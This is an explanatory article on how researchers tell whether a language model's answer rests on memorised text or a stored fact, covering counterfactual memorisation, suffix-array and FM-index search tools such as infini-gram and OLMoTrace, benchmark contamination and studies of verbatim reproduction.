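# Memorised text or stored fact: how to tell what a language model's answer rests on and trace it to the training data

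## What it means for an answer to come from stored text or from a stored fact

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. A chatbot built on one writes by repeatedly choosing a continuation and adding it to the text. Such models answer many factual questions correctly without looking anything up, so their answers must draw on the text they were trained on, but it is harder to tell how. A model may reproduce or reword a passage from that text. Or training may have stored the fact itself, which the model can then use to answer many differently worded questions and combine with other facts. The difference affects whether a model that scores well on a test will also do well on new questions, and whether anyone can identify the document behind an answer that turns out to be wrong, private or under copyright.

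### Predicting the next token

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of over 250 studies, gives the example "This is preposterous!", which might be split into six tokens, including "prepo", "ster" and "ous". At each position in a text, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which generally contains 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses a body of text called the pretraining corpus. It adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Pretraining has no separate step for learning facts, so it adjusts the weights in the same way for a sentence about a novelist's birthplace as for a cookie notice.

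Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage. Because long passages always come out with tiny probabilities, researchers usually report perplexity, which averages over the n tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) )

A model that gave every token of a passage a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4 on it. Low perplexity means the model predicted the passage well, but not necessarily that it memorised the passage, since some text is easy to predict for anyone who reads English. A claim of memorisation therefore needs a comparison with text the model never saw.

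An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens or words. For example, "born in Cape Town" is a 4-gram of words. Many searches of training data look for n-grams that appear in both an output and a document. Researchers also use n-gram counts to test whether a model's probabilities correlate with the frequencies in its training data, which is called distributional memorisation.

### The Pile, Dolma and the models trained on them

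Searching or counting requires the corpus, and the companies with the strongest models don't release theirs. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) note in *Dolma* that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their data, often not even its size, and that Llama 2 and Mistral came with downloadable weights but no corpus. Outsiders can question these models but can't compare the answers with the training text. Nearly all the direct evidence therefore comes from a few model families whose makers also published the training text.

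The oldest corpus still in heavy use is the Pile, assembled by the research group EleutherAI. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources. Filtered web pages make up 18% of it by weight, biomedical articles from PubMed Central 14% and a collection of books called Books3 12%. The rest includes court opinions, patents, computer code and emails from the company Enron. The researchers repeated the sources they thought best. English Wikipedia appears three times in each pass over the corpus, so a model trained on one full pass is trained on every Wikipedia sentence at least three times.

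EleutherAI's Pythia models are the standard subjects for work on the Pile. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. The models in each set were trained on the same data in the same order. The team saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights at successive points in training) for each of the 16 models and published a tool that reconstructs every batch of text, so a researcher can look up what a model had been trained on by a given step. Biderman and colleagues used this to test whether a passage's place in the training order affects its chance of being memorised, and found that it does not.

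Finding a text in the Pile does not prove that a standard Pythia model saw it in training. These models trained on about 300 billion tokens, while the Pile contains 334 billion by the same tokeniser, so they may never have seen up to a tenth of the corpus.

Dolma is roughly ten times as large. It comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that trains the OLMo models. Soldaini and colleagues report 3.06 trillion tokens in 4.4 billion documents. About four-fifths of the tokens come from web pages, and the rest from code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, public-domain books and Wikipedia. They left out Books3, which was by then the subject of copyright suits. Later OLMo models used more text. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2* page, the second-generation models with 7 and 13 billion parameters trained on up to 5 trillion tokens, and the one with 32 billion parameters trained on up to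 6 trillion.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Dolma 3, the data built for the third generation of Olmo models. The team released a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and the mix of 5.93 trillion that they drew from it for pretraining. The pool holds 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks, but the mix holds only 4.24 million, so an encyclopedia article found in the pool may well have played no part in pretraining. The team also removed duplicates from the web text, cutting it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, and then deliberately repeated some pages, including up to seven copies of those that a classifier rated highest. A "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens followed pretraining. It includes several billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers, some of them made from Wikipedia, so the same fact can occur once as an encyclopedia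 sentence and again as a quiz item.

These models, especially the older ones, are much weaker than the best closed models. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released five models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, as a modern successor to Pythia. Its announcement, *Introducing Olmicro*, says that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Pythia models recall few facts, so applying findings about their factual recall to a frontier system is an extrapolation. But the alternative is usually worse because, as Ai2 noted the same day, researchers often have only the final weights of most large models.

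### Five explanations of one correct answer

Suppose someone asks a language model, "In what city was J. M. Coetzee born?", and it correctly answers "Cape Town". The model could have produced this answer in at least five ways.

The model may have reproduced a passage from its training data. For example, the data might have included an encyclopedia entry that begins with Coetzee's name and place of birth. If the question was close enough to the entry's opening words, the model could have continued with the entry's text.

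The model may have paraphrased a few passages, such as two or three biographical notes. In that case, no single sentence supplied the wording, but the model would have got the answer wrong if it had not been trained on those notes.

A language model may have parametric knowledge of a person's birthplace, meaning that the fact is stored in its weights and the model can state it without outside documents when asked in many different wordings. Hundreds of training documents may have contributed to this knowledge without any one of them being essential.

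The model may have inferred the answer. For example, one page in the corpus might name the hospital where Coetzee was born and another might give the hospital's city, while no page contains both facts.

The model may also have guessed. Coetzee is a common surname in South Africa, and Cape Town is among the country's largest cities, so a model with no information about this particular man could have a good chance of answering correctly.

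The explanations differ in what they predict for five kinds of test. "Removing the source documents" means training a model afresh without them.

| Explanation | Exact search of the corpus | Search by meaning | Rewording the question | Removing the source documents | Using the fact in a further inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation of a passage | Finds the passage, if the output is long enough to be distinctive | Finds the same passage | Answer fails once the wording departs from the passage | Answer disappears when all copies go | Fails, unless the passage also contains the conclusion |
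| Paraphrase of a few passages | Finds only short, common phrases | Finds a few close matches | Answer survives wordings near those passages | Answer disappears when those few go | Mostly fails |
| Fact reachable from many wordings | May find matches, but does not need to | Finds many statements of the fact | Answer survives | Answer survives the loss of any few; fades when nearly all go | Often succeeds |
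| Inference from other facts | Finds no statement of the answer | Finds the premises, in separate documents | Answer survives if the premises remain reachable | Answer survives the loss of direct statements, not of the premises | Can succeed, with more room for error |
| Lucky guess | Nothing that links Coetzee to the city is needed | Finds text about similar people and places | Answer may change, or stay at the same default | No change | Right only when the default happens to be right |

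Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. Coetzee won the Nobel Prize, so any large web corpus will state his birthplace many times, and a search will find it whichever explanation is true. A successful search is therefore weak evidence when the fact is famous. A thorough search by meaning that found no statement of his birthplace would be more informative, because it would rule out both recitation and paraphrase. Rewording the question can also mislead. A model that answers "Cape Town" for every South African writer will pass any number of reworded questions about Coetzee. A question about another writer, such as Nadine Gordimer, who was born in the town of Springs, would reveal the pattern.

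The reply alone does not show which of the five cases applies, because it is the same two words in each. Those words also occur in an enormous number of documents that have nothing to do with Coetzee. A full sentence, "J. M. Coetzee was born in Cape Town", is only limited help, because a person who had never read that exact sentence would word it the same way. The model's confidence does not settle the question either, since recitation and solid factual recall both give high probabilities, and a strong default can too.

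Longer outputs have the same problem in a milder form. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked to count from 1 to 1000. The model will produce a long string that is certainly in its training data, but it could have produced that string by following the pattern, without ever having seen it.

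### Why the difference is one of degree

A language model stores texts and facts in the same set of weights, shaped by the same training on the same documents. The model learns a fact from passages that state it. If the corpus states a person's birthplace only once, the model may be able to complete that sentence but not use the fact in any other way. As more documents state the fact in different words, more questions may elicit it, and the answer depends less on any one document. There is no obvious point at which memorised text becomes a stored fact. The same model can also give the same answer in different ways, by reciting an encyclopedia entry when the prompt resembles it and by a more general process when it doesn't.

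Ghosh and colleagues compare an English speaker and a German speaker who each learn a paragraph of German by heart. Both can recite it perfectly, but the German speaker has memorised less, because knowing the language lets them predict much of what comes next. On this view, the amount of memorisation in a model's output is what remains after subtracting what the model could have predicted from everything else it learned. Their experiments also suggest that some memorisation is unavoidable. They trained models on artificial languages with known grammars, and by the time a model had learned the language as well as it ever would, it had often memorised some of its training strings.

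So it is more useful to measure how many wordings of a question prompt the model to give the answer, how many documents would have to be removed from the training data before it no longer could, and how far it can use the answer in further reasoning.

### Copying words, sentences and ideas

*Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (Lee, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses an older classification from plagiarism research, which distinguishes three kinds of reuse. Verbatim plagiarism copies words or phrases exactly. Paraphrase plagiarism restates a text sentence by sentence, by using synonyms, changing the word order or translating it into another language and back. Idea plagiarism repeats the core content at a different length, for instance by condensing a long passage.

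They looked for all three in text generated by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. OpenAI never released the model's training data, so they compared the output with OpenWebText, a public recreation of that data. For each generated document, a search engine fetched the ten most similar training documents and an alignment program looked for matching segments. Apparent paraphrases went through two further checks. In one sample of 10,000 documents from the original model, 47 contained verbatim reuse, 16 paraphrase and 5 reuse of ideas. They also tested a version trained further on papers about COVID-19, limited to the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Of its 10,000 documents, 46 copied text from those papers word for word, but 548 paraphrased them and 485 reused their ideas, nearly all of which an exact search would have missed.

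The true rates are probably higher, because on a labelled set of GPT-2 text the detector caught 87% of the verbatim cases, 79% of the paraphrases and only 30% of the reused ideas.

The three categories describe a resemblance between two texts but don't establish its cause. One of the paraphrases that Lee and colleagues print is a generated sentence saying that cardiovascular disease, diabetes and hypertension raise the risk of severe COVID-19. The matching training passage says this, but a great many other papers in a corpus of 500,000 articles on the disease surely do too, and a model that had simply learned the fact would write much the same sentence. To call an output a paraphrase of memorised text in the strict sense, one has to show that it depends on the model having seen the particular passage it matches.

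### Counterfactual memorisation

The most direct way to show dependence is to take the passage away and train again. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this into a definition. Let A be a training procedure, S a random subset of the corpus, and M(A(S), x) the share of tokens in document x that a model trained on S predicts correctly. The counterfactual memorisation of x is then

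mem(x) = E[ M(A(S), x) | x in S ] − E[ M(A(S), x) | x not in S ]

where E is the average over random subsets and over the randomness of training itself. The first term is how well models do on the document when they have trained on it, the second how well they do when they haven't. A 1937 news report printed all in capitals scored 0.65: training on it raised the share of its tokens that models got right by 65 percentage points. A stock-options notice written to a template scored 0.04, because the corpus was full of notices just like it.

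The counterfactual influence of x on a different text x′ is the difference in accuracy on x′ between models trained with x and models trained without it. In the Coetzee example, this comes close to measuring how much a given biography raises the model's accuracy on the sentence about his birthplace. The strongest influences Zhang and colleagues found were between almost identical texts, in one case two copies of the same news article from the same website. They suspected that more capable models would show strong influence between texts that share a meaning but no wording, though their own models were too small to test this.

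The score is designed to filter out what many documents share ("Paris is a city in France") and keep what the model could have got from only one, so common knowledge scores low. Among documents with near-copies in the corpus, the score fell as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. A score near zero for every biography of Coetzee would therefore show that no single one was necessary, but the model might still need at least one of them. Testing that would mean removing every document that states his birthplace, including those worded in ways that a search fails to catch.

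Other definitions can rank the same texts in the opposite order. Ghosh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an artificial language and tracked three strings that appeared at different frequencies. One test counted a string as memorised once the model's prediction error on it fell below a fixed threshold. By that test, the model memorised the most frequent string first, after 6 passes over the data, and the rarest last, after 12. The counterfactual test reversed this order. The model could predict the frequent string fairly well from the rest of the language, so training on the string itself took longer to make a difference. Any claim that a model "memorised" something therefore depends on which test was used.

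The counterfactual test comes closest of these tests to showing where an answer came from, but it takes too much computation to use on large models. It compares models trained with a document to models trained without it, and it needs many of each because two training runs differ by chance more than a single document can change them. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each corpus they studied, each on a random quarter of the documents, and used the same 400 to score every document. They used models with about 112 million parameters and cut each corpus to about 2 million documents.

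Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model once would cost about $2 million, based on the training times that Ettinger and colleagues report and their assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Four hundred runs on a quarter of the data each would cost as much as a hundred full runs, or roughly $200 million, and would cover only one corpus and one size of model.

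## Searching the training data for exact matches to a model's output

Searching a corpus takes far less computation than retraining a model. A search can show, often in a fraction of a second, whether the training data contains a phrase from the model's output, how many times, and in which documents, though it can't measure a document's effect. Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so researchers build an index first.

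### How a suffix array works

Several of the main search tools use an index called a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some point to the end, so a text of twelve words has twelve suffixes. Take the sentence "Coetzee was born in Cape Town and Gordimer was born in Springs", number its words from 1 to 12, and sort the suffixes alphabetically, ignoring capitals:

| Row | Starts at word | Text from there on | Word before it |
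|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | and Gordimer was born in Springs | Town |
| 2 | 3 | born in Cape Town and Gordimer … | was |
| 3 | 10 | born in Springs | was |
| 4 | 5 | Cape Town and Gordimer was … | in |
| 5 | 1 | Coetzee was born in Cape … | (none) |
| 6 | 8 | Gordimer was born in Springs | and |
| 7 | 4 | in Cape Town and Gordimer … | born |
| 8 | 11 | in Springs | born |
| 9 | 12 | Springs | in |
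| 10 | 6 | Town and Gordimer was born … | Cape |
| 11 | 2 | was born in Cape Town … | Coetzee |
| 12 | 9 | was born in Springs | Gordimer |

The suffix array is just the column of starting positions: 7, 3, 10, 5, 1, 8, 4, 11, 12, 6, 2, 9. A program can work out the rest of the table from these numbers and the sentence.

A search for "was born in" starts near the middle, at row 6, which begins with "Gordimer". That comes before "was" in the alphabet, so the phrase must be further down. Row 9, halfway through the remaining rows, begins with "Springs", which is still too early. Row 11 begins with the phrase, as does row 12 but not row 10, so the phrase occurs twice, starting at words 2 and 9.

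Sorting puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program can count them by finding the first and last. Each comparison halves the number of rows left to search, so a corpus of a trillion tokens takes about 40 comparisons, and doubling its size adds only one more.

### Infini-gram

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built suffix arrays for four public corpora, including the Pile and Dolma, with 5 trillion tokens in total. Their search engine, also called infini-gram, stores each token as a two-byte number and each entry of the suffix array as a five-byte pointer. The index takes 7 bytes per token, 3.5 times as much as the tokenised text alone. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, one machine with 128 processors built the index in about two days, and it took up 10 terabytes of disk. The older approach, a table of every n-gram with its count, would take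 28 terabytes for the 5-grams in the same corpus and couldn't be used to look up longer phrases.

Counting how often a phrase occurs takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and the length of the phrase hardly matters. In one benchmark on the larger corpus, counting a two-token sequence took 20 milliseconds and counting a thousand-token sequence took 19. Most of that time goes to reading from disk, because fetching a page of data takes much longer than comparing the text on it.

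Counts can also produce predictions. An n-gram language model estimates how likely a word is to come next by checking how often it followed the same few words in the corpus. Most such models look back at no more than four words. Liu and colleagues removed this limit and called the result an infinity-gram model:

P(word | context) = count(c followed by the word) / count(c)

Here c is the longest ending of the context that occurs in the corpus. Suppose the corpus is the twelve-word sentence and the context is "The novelist was born in". The corpus contains neither the whole context nor "novelist was born in", so the model drops words from the front, a process called backoff, until it reaches "was born in", which occurs twice. "Cape" and "Springs" each follow the phrase once, so each gets a probability of one half, and every other word gets zero. If the context is "Coetzee was born in", the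 model finds it in full and gives "Cape" a probability of 1.

Ordinary backoff keeps shortening the context whenever the particular next word has a count of zero, so its probabilities need a correction to add up to one. The infinity-gram model stops shortening it as soon as the context itself has a match, so it needs no correction.

An infinity-gram model predicts text only by looking up matches in stored text, so its accuracy gives an idea of how well lookup alone can work. Liu and colleagues built one on the Pile, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with their test texts. It predicted 47% of the tokens in those texts correctly, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model, and more than 75% where the matching context was at least 15 tokens long. It was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names that the text had already begun. It was not very good at recalling facts, such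 as which name comes next, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it had too little context. They also mention evidence that it did much better than Llama 2 70B on fill-in-the-blank tests of factual knowledge such as LAMA, so how well it recalls facts may depend heavily on the wording of the test.

### A smaller index for larger corpora

At 7 bytes per token, an index of the whole public web would be impractically large. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed alternative called an FM-index, which is common in genetics. Instead of the text, an FM-index stores the last column of the table above, which holds the word before each suffix.

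A program can search using only that column, working backwards from the end of the phrase. A search for "was born in" starts with the rows that begin with "in", rows 7 and 8. The word before is "born" in both, so "born in" also occurs twice. Copies of the same word keep the same order in the last column as in the sorted rows, so these two copies of "born" match rows 2 and 3, the two rows that start with "born". The word before both of those is "was", which leads to rows 11 and 12. The column also compresses well because it tends to contain runs of the same word, such as "was, was" and "born, born". A program can reconstruct the original text from it. Infini-gram mini keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and recalculates the others when it needs them.

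The real index works with bytes, not words. It takes up 44% as much space as the text, about 7% of the size of a standard suffix-array index, but is slower to search. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile and three months of web crawls, in the equivalent of 50 days on one machine. Counting the occurrences of a string of up to ten bytes takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting those of a 1,000-byte string takes 8 to 25 seconds, depending on the corpus.

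Xu and colleagues used the index to look for 24 widely used language model tests, and found more than trivial overlap for 12 of them. They counted an item as "dirty" if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches occurred in the corpus. Most of the contaminated questions appeared with the correct answer, so a model that gets them right may be reciting the answer from memory. SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, had the highest share of dirty items, at up to 40%. For reading comprehension tests, however, they searched for the passage the model has to read, not the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so finding one in web text doesn't mean that the test itself had leaked.

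### Counting documents that contain several phrases

It is often useful to know how many documents mention two things together, such as "Coetzee" and "Cape Town". Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, presented a toolkit called WIMBD that can count them. WIMBD uses the search engine Elasticsearch, which keeps a list of the documents that contain each word. To search for several phrases, it finds the documents that their lists have in common. Infini-gram can also fetch documents that contain a combination of phrases, but it counts occurrences of a single phrase, while WIMBD counts documents.

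Elazar and colleagues used this to check 82 test datasets against four corpora. Each item in these datasets has at least two parts, such as a pair of sentences to compare, and they counted an item as contaminated if a single document contained all its parts. They found little or no contamination in 67 of the datasets. But RedPajama, a public imitation of the training data for the first Llama models, contained every item of COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect.

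They describe these rates as upper bounds, since a document may contain all the parts of an item without containing the item. This is most likely in very long documents. The longest in the Pile is an encyclopedia of the social sciences with 28 million tokens, which must contain many pairs of unrelated phrases. The same caution applies to counting documents that mention both Coetzee and Cape Town, since some will be long lists of writers and cities rather than texts that state his birthplace.

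Duplicates also affect the counts, since ten matching documents may be ten copies of one page. WIMBD found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile have an exact copy elsewhere in the dataset, largely because the Pile's makers repeated some sources on purpose.

### OLMoTrace

With these tools, the user has to decide which phrase to look up. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Ai2 that selects the phrases automatically from a chatbot's whole response. It highlights parts of the response that occur word for word in the model's training data and shows documents that contain them. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from every stage of the model's training.

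OLMoTrace first finds the maximal matching spans, which are stretches of the response that occur in the training data and aren't part of a longer matching stretch. A span can't continue past a full stop or a line break, or begin or end in the middle of a word.

OLMoTrace does roughly one search per token, because a response of 450 tokens contains about 100,000 stretches, too many to look up one by one. Each search looks up the text from one token to the end of the response. The training data will hardly ever contain all of that text, but the search still finds where it would belong in the sorted list. The row that shares the longest beginning with it must be directly above or below that place. Suppose a response ends with "was born in Durban" and the corpus is the sentence about Coetzee and Gordimer. "Was born in Durban" would go between rows 11 and 12, which both share its first three words,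 so the longest match is "was born in". OLMoTrace then discards the shorter matches "born in" and "in", because the longer one includes them.

The second step is to choose the rarest spans. OLMoTrace scores each span by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, so long spans with unusual words score lowest. It keeps the lowest-scoring spans, one for every 20 tokens of the response, or 23 for a response of average length. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans, but the documents retrieved this way were less relevant.

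OLMoTrace then retrieves up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping spans into a single highlight and combines excerpts from the same document. As a result, a highlighted passage may not occur as a whole in any training document, because its first half may be in one document and its second half in another.

Finally, OLMoTrace ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives more weight to rare words. The query is the user's prompt plus the model's response. Brighter highlights mark the spans whose documents score highest. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the spans and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

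Liu and colleagues also had an expert score the relevance of the top five documents for each conversation from 0 to 3. If a user had asked about the symptoms of breast cancer, a document on heart attacks would get 0, one on cancer in general 1, one on side effects of breast cancer treatment 2, and one on a specific symptom of breast cancer 3. The top document averaged 1.90, and the top five averaged 1.43. GPT-4o's scores correlated fairly well with the expert's (0.73), so the team used it for scoring while they adjusted the system. In the final version, GPT-4o rated 63% of the top documents and 55% of the top five as relevant, meaning a score of 2 or 3. These scores measure only whether a document is on topic, and a document can be on topic without having affected the response.

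The paper warns readers not to interpret the documents as causes of the response, or as evidence that it is true. Ai2 was less careful in its announcement of Olmo 3, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in November 2025. The announcement claimed that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why", which exact matching can't establish. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, more accurately describes OLMoTrace as mainly a retrieval tool for finding text that a model may have memorised.

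According to Ai2, OLMoTrace covered three models when it launched in April 2025: OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B 7B Instruct. Ai2 extended OLMoTrace to Olmo 3, including the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3-Think, when Ettinger and colleagues released those models that November. The method would work for any model, but only someone with the full training data can run it.

### How much of a model's output is in its training data

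*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) measures how much of the text written by Pythia models also occurs in the Pile. Earlier researchers had done this for models trained on a corpus about 3% as large. The measure is n-gram novelty, the share of n-grams in a text that never occur in the training data. For example, if the training data were "hello" and "world" and a model wrote "lloyd", one of its five letters would be new (y), as would two of its four pairs (oy and yd), two of its three triples (loy and oyd), and both of its four-letter sequences.

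Any new text will share short phrases with a large corpus, so matches in a model's output need to be compared with a baseline. One study found held-out text from the Pile unsuitable for this, because a quarter of the held-out documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set, which suggests that many were partial copies. The study instead used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was compiled.

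When the largest Pythia model generated text freely, 93% of its 10-grams (sequences of ten tokens) were new, meaning they did not appear in the training data, compared with 98% for the human authors. But 8% of the model's token pairs were new, compared with 5% of the humans'. Larger models repeated more of their training data, as did models with less randomness in their choice of tokens. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls this randomness, from 1 to 0.5 reduced the share of new 10-grams in the largest model's text to 71%. This matters because many applications use low temperatures.

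Much of what the model copied was licences and standard code. For example, it produced a 64-token passage from the Apache software licence that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. These results are for models that are now old and weak, but the later studies also found a lot of boilerplate.

Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, studied the text a model is most confident about. Some researchers had suggested that a model that gives high probabilities to a long run of tokens is either copying its training data or stuck in a loop. To test this, Wuhrmann and colleagues used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia and four specialised subjects: cryptography, drugs, genetics and nuclear physics. For each subject, they took a random excerpt of 20 to 40 tokens from each of 40 Wikipedia articles in the Pile and had the model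 continue each excerpt five times.

They then looked for sequences in which the model had given every token a probability of at least 0.9. They divided these into overlapping six-token windows, so a nine-token sequence produced four windows, and used infini-gram to search the Pile for each one. Of the 4,701 windows, 41% had at least one exact match. The share ranged from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs, perhaps because the Pile contains a lot of biomedical literature, which has long and repetitive drug names.

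They sorted the windows into four classes by number of matches:

| Subject | Windows | No match | 1–4 matches | 5–49 matches | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1,336 | 62% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| Drugs | 988 | 33% | 7.5% | 9.3% | 50% |
| Genetics | 1,337 | 64% | 7.7% | 11% | 17% |
| Nuclear physics | 1,040 | 75% | 8.1% | 9.3% | 8% |

The four classes are "synthetic coherence", "memorization", "segmental replication" and "frequently encountered text". About a fifth of the windows were in the two middle classes, with few enough matches for a person to read all the documents. In one case, the model was explaining message authentication codes, which let a recipient check that nobody has altered a message. One window had a single match in the Pile, in documentation for software that computes such codes. The shared topic makes that document a plausible source, but the matching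 words were part of a remark that the key is a secret known only to the sender and the recipient, which is a natural way to describe it.

The counts don't fully justify the names of the classes. Wuhrmann and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the thresholds of 5 and 50 arbitrarily. One of their examples of memorisation is "alcohol, sugar, water, and", a phrase that anyone might write. It is classed as memorised only because it occurs fewer than five times in the Pile.

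The prompts came from the Pile, and 21% of the windows repeated part of the prompt, which inflates the number of matches. The search probably also missed some matches, because the infini-gram index stores text as tokens and uses a different tokeniser from Pythia. If the two tokenisers split a phrase differently, the search can fail even though the Pile contains the phrase. The true share of windows with a match may therefore be higher than 41%. An index of bytes, like that of infini-gram mini, would avoid the tokeniser mismatch.

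Even so, the study is evidence against treating confidence as a sign of copying. Many of the unmatched windows are ordinary technical prose, such as "the exchanged keys are computationally indistinguishable from". Others may be explained by repetition, since a model can easily be confident about a sentence it has just written, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. In one sample in the paper, the model writes "Standards provide a focus for cryptanalysis" and soon writes it again.

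### Reproduction without an attempt to extract it

Most research on memorisation tests whether a model can reproduce its training data when someone tries to make it do so. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared this with how often models do so when no one is trying to make them. They tested the 32-billion-parameter base model of Olmo 3 and two 7-billion-parameter models: Comma, trained on openly licensed English text, and DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained further on Danish and English.

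Barmina and colleagues checked every output against the training data. Liu and colleagues describe the core of OLMoTrace as open source, but Barmina and colleagues found that only the interface to infini-gram was public, so they wrote their own version, SimpleTrace. It finds the same longest matches as OLMoTrace and runs about 19 times faster on Olmo 3's training data. It merges overlapping spans only if a training document contains the combined passage.

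The models wrote up to 256 tokens in each of five situations. They received either no prompt, a single common word, an everyday sentence, a sentence from a source similar to the training data, or the first 50 tokens of a training document. The last, called a prefix attack, is a standard way to extract memorised text. The researchers removed any everyday sentence, or sentence from a similar source, that was in the training data. For Olmo 3, this ruled out 826 of the 2,000 everyday English sentences they had collected.

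Short matches often occur by chance, so matches of at least 50 tokens are the most informative. When prompted with everyday sentences, the models produced such a match in 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs, depending on the model and corpus. The rate was 1.4% to 2.8% after sentences similar to the training data and 9.0% to 13.6% after the openings of training documents. With no prompt, it ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%. The highest rate was for Olmo 3, where 72 of the 100 matches that the researchers inspected were code or coding exercises. The lowest was for DFM Decoder on its English data, since it mostly wrote Danish when it had no prompt.

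To compare the situations, the researchers defined a propensity score:

propensity = a / (a + b)

Here a is the amount of training text a model reproduces in one of the first four situations, and b is the amount it reproduces in a prefix attack. A score of 0.5 means the two are equal. For near-verbatim copying, the scores were between 0.02 and 0.20 after both kinds of sentence, but 0.74 for Olmo 3 with no prompt. The score is a ratio, so a model that copies a lot can have the same score as one that copies very little.

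These results suggest that a model seldom recites long passages in response to an ordinary sentence. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because all three models tested were base models, which lack the later training that teaches a model to answer questions. Requests that name a book or an author might lead to more copying, but the prompts included none. The 50-token threshold also excludes nearly all answers to factual questions, so these figures would miss a model that recited "J. M. Coetzee was born in Cape Town" from an encyclopedia every time someone asked.

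### What a match or its absence leaves undecided

A match proves that the training data contains the words, but not that the model copied them. Liu and colleagues give an example from AIME, an American mathematics competition. OLMo solved a problem correctly, and OLMoTrace found one line of its solution in the post-training data. The line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model may have copied the line, or it may have done the calculation and written it in the same standard notation.

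Even when a model is clearly reciting, a search may not identify the source. In the study by Barmina and colleagues, the long matches from Olmo 3 typically began with text that occurs dozens of times in its training data. A search can list these copies but can't separate their effects on the model. The prefix attacks show how easily one could pick the wrong document. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens of the document in its prompt in at most 2.2% of cases. It produced 50-token matches much more often, but most were with other documents.

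Finding no match is also inconclusive, because small changes can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming the variables and functions, which doesn't change what the code does. OLMoTrace worked well on pieces of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed item. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point scale than another method, HST, at ranking the true source first. Each new name broke the match, leaving only short fragments that many other programs also contained.

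Rewording can also hide a prose source from an exact-match search. Suppose a model writes that the author of *Disgrace* is a native of Cape Town. The longest match might be "is a native of Cape Town", in documents about other people. The search would return the same match whether the model had paraphrased a biography of the author, J. M. Coetzee, recalled a stored fact or inferred the answer.

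## When a match is evidence of memorisation: comparison with text the model never saw

A model can produce a phrase from its training data simply because the phrase is easy to predict, as "America" is after "the United States of". To show that a match is evidence of memorisation, researchers need to know how often the same model, prompted the same way, produces equally long passages from similar text it never saw.

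Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, use a deliberately silly experiment to show that an exact match need not be evidence of memorisation. They gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia entries and told it to repeat them. It exactly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from entries that appeared after its training data ends.

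Cooper and colleagues found a similar problem with a method that other researchers had proposed in earnest. The method searches for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the string is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues tried a version with a looser criterion for success on Llama 2 13B. It worked for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing every shot you don't take, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training. The prompt for Brunson's remark contained several words from it. Passing this test is therefore poor evidence that Llama had memorised the Gretzky line, although it may have.

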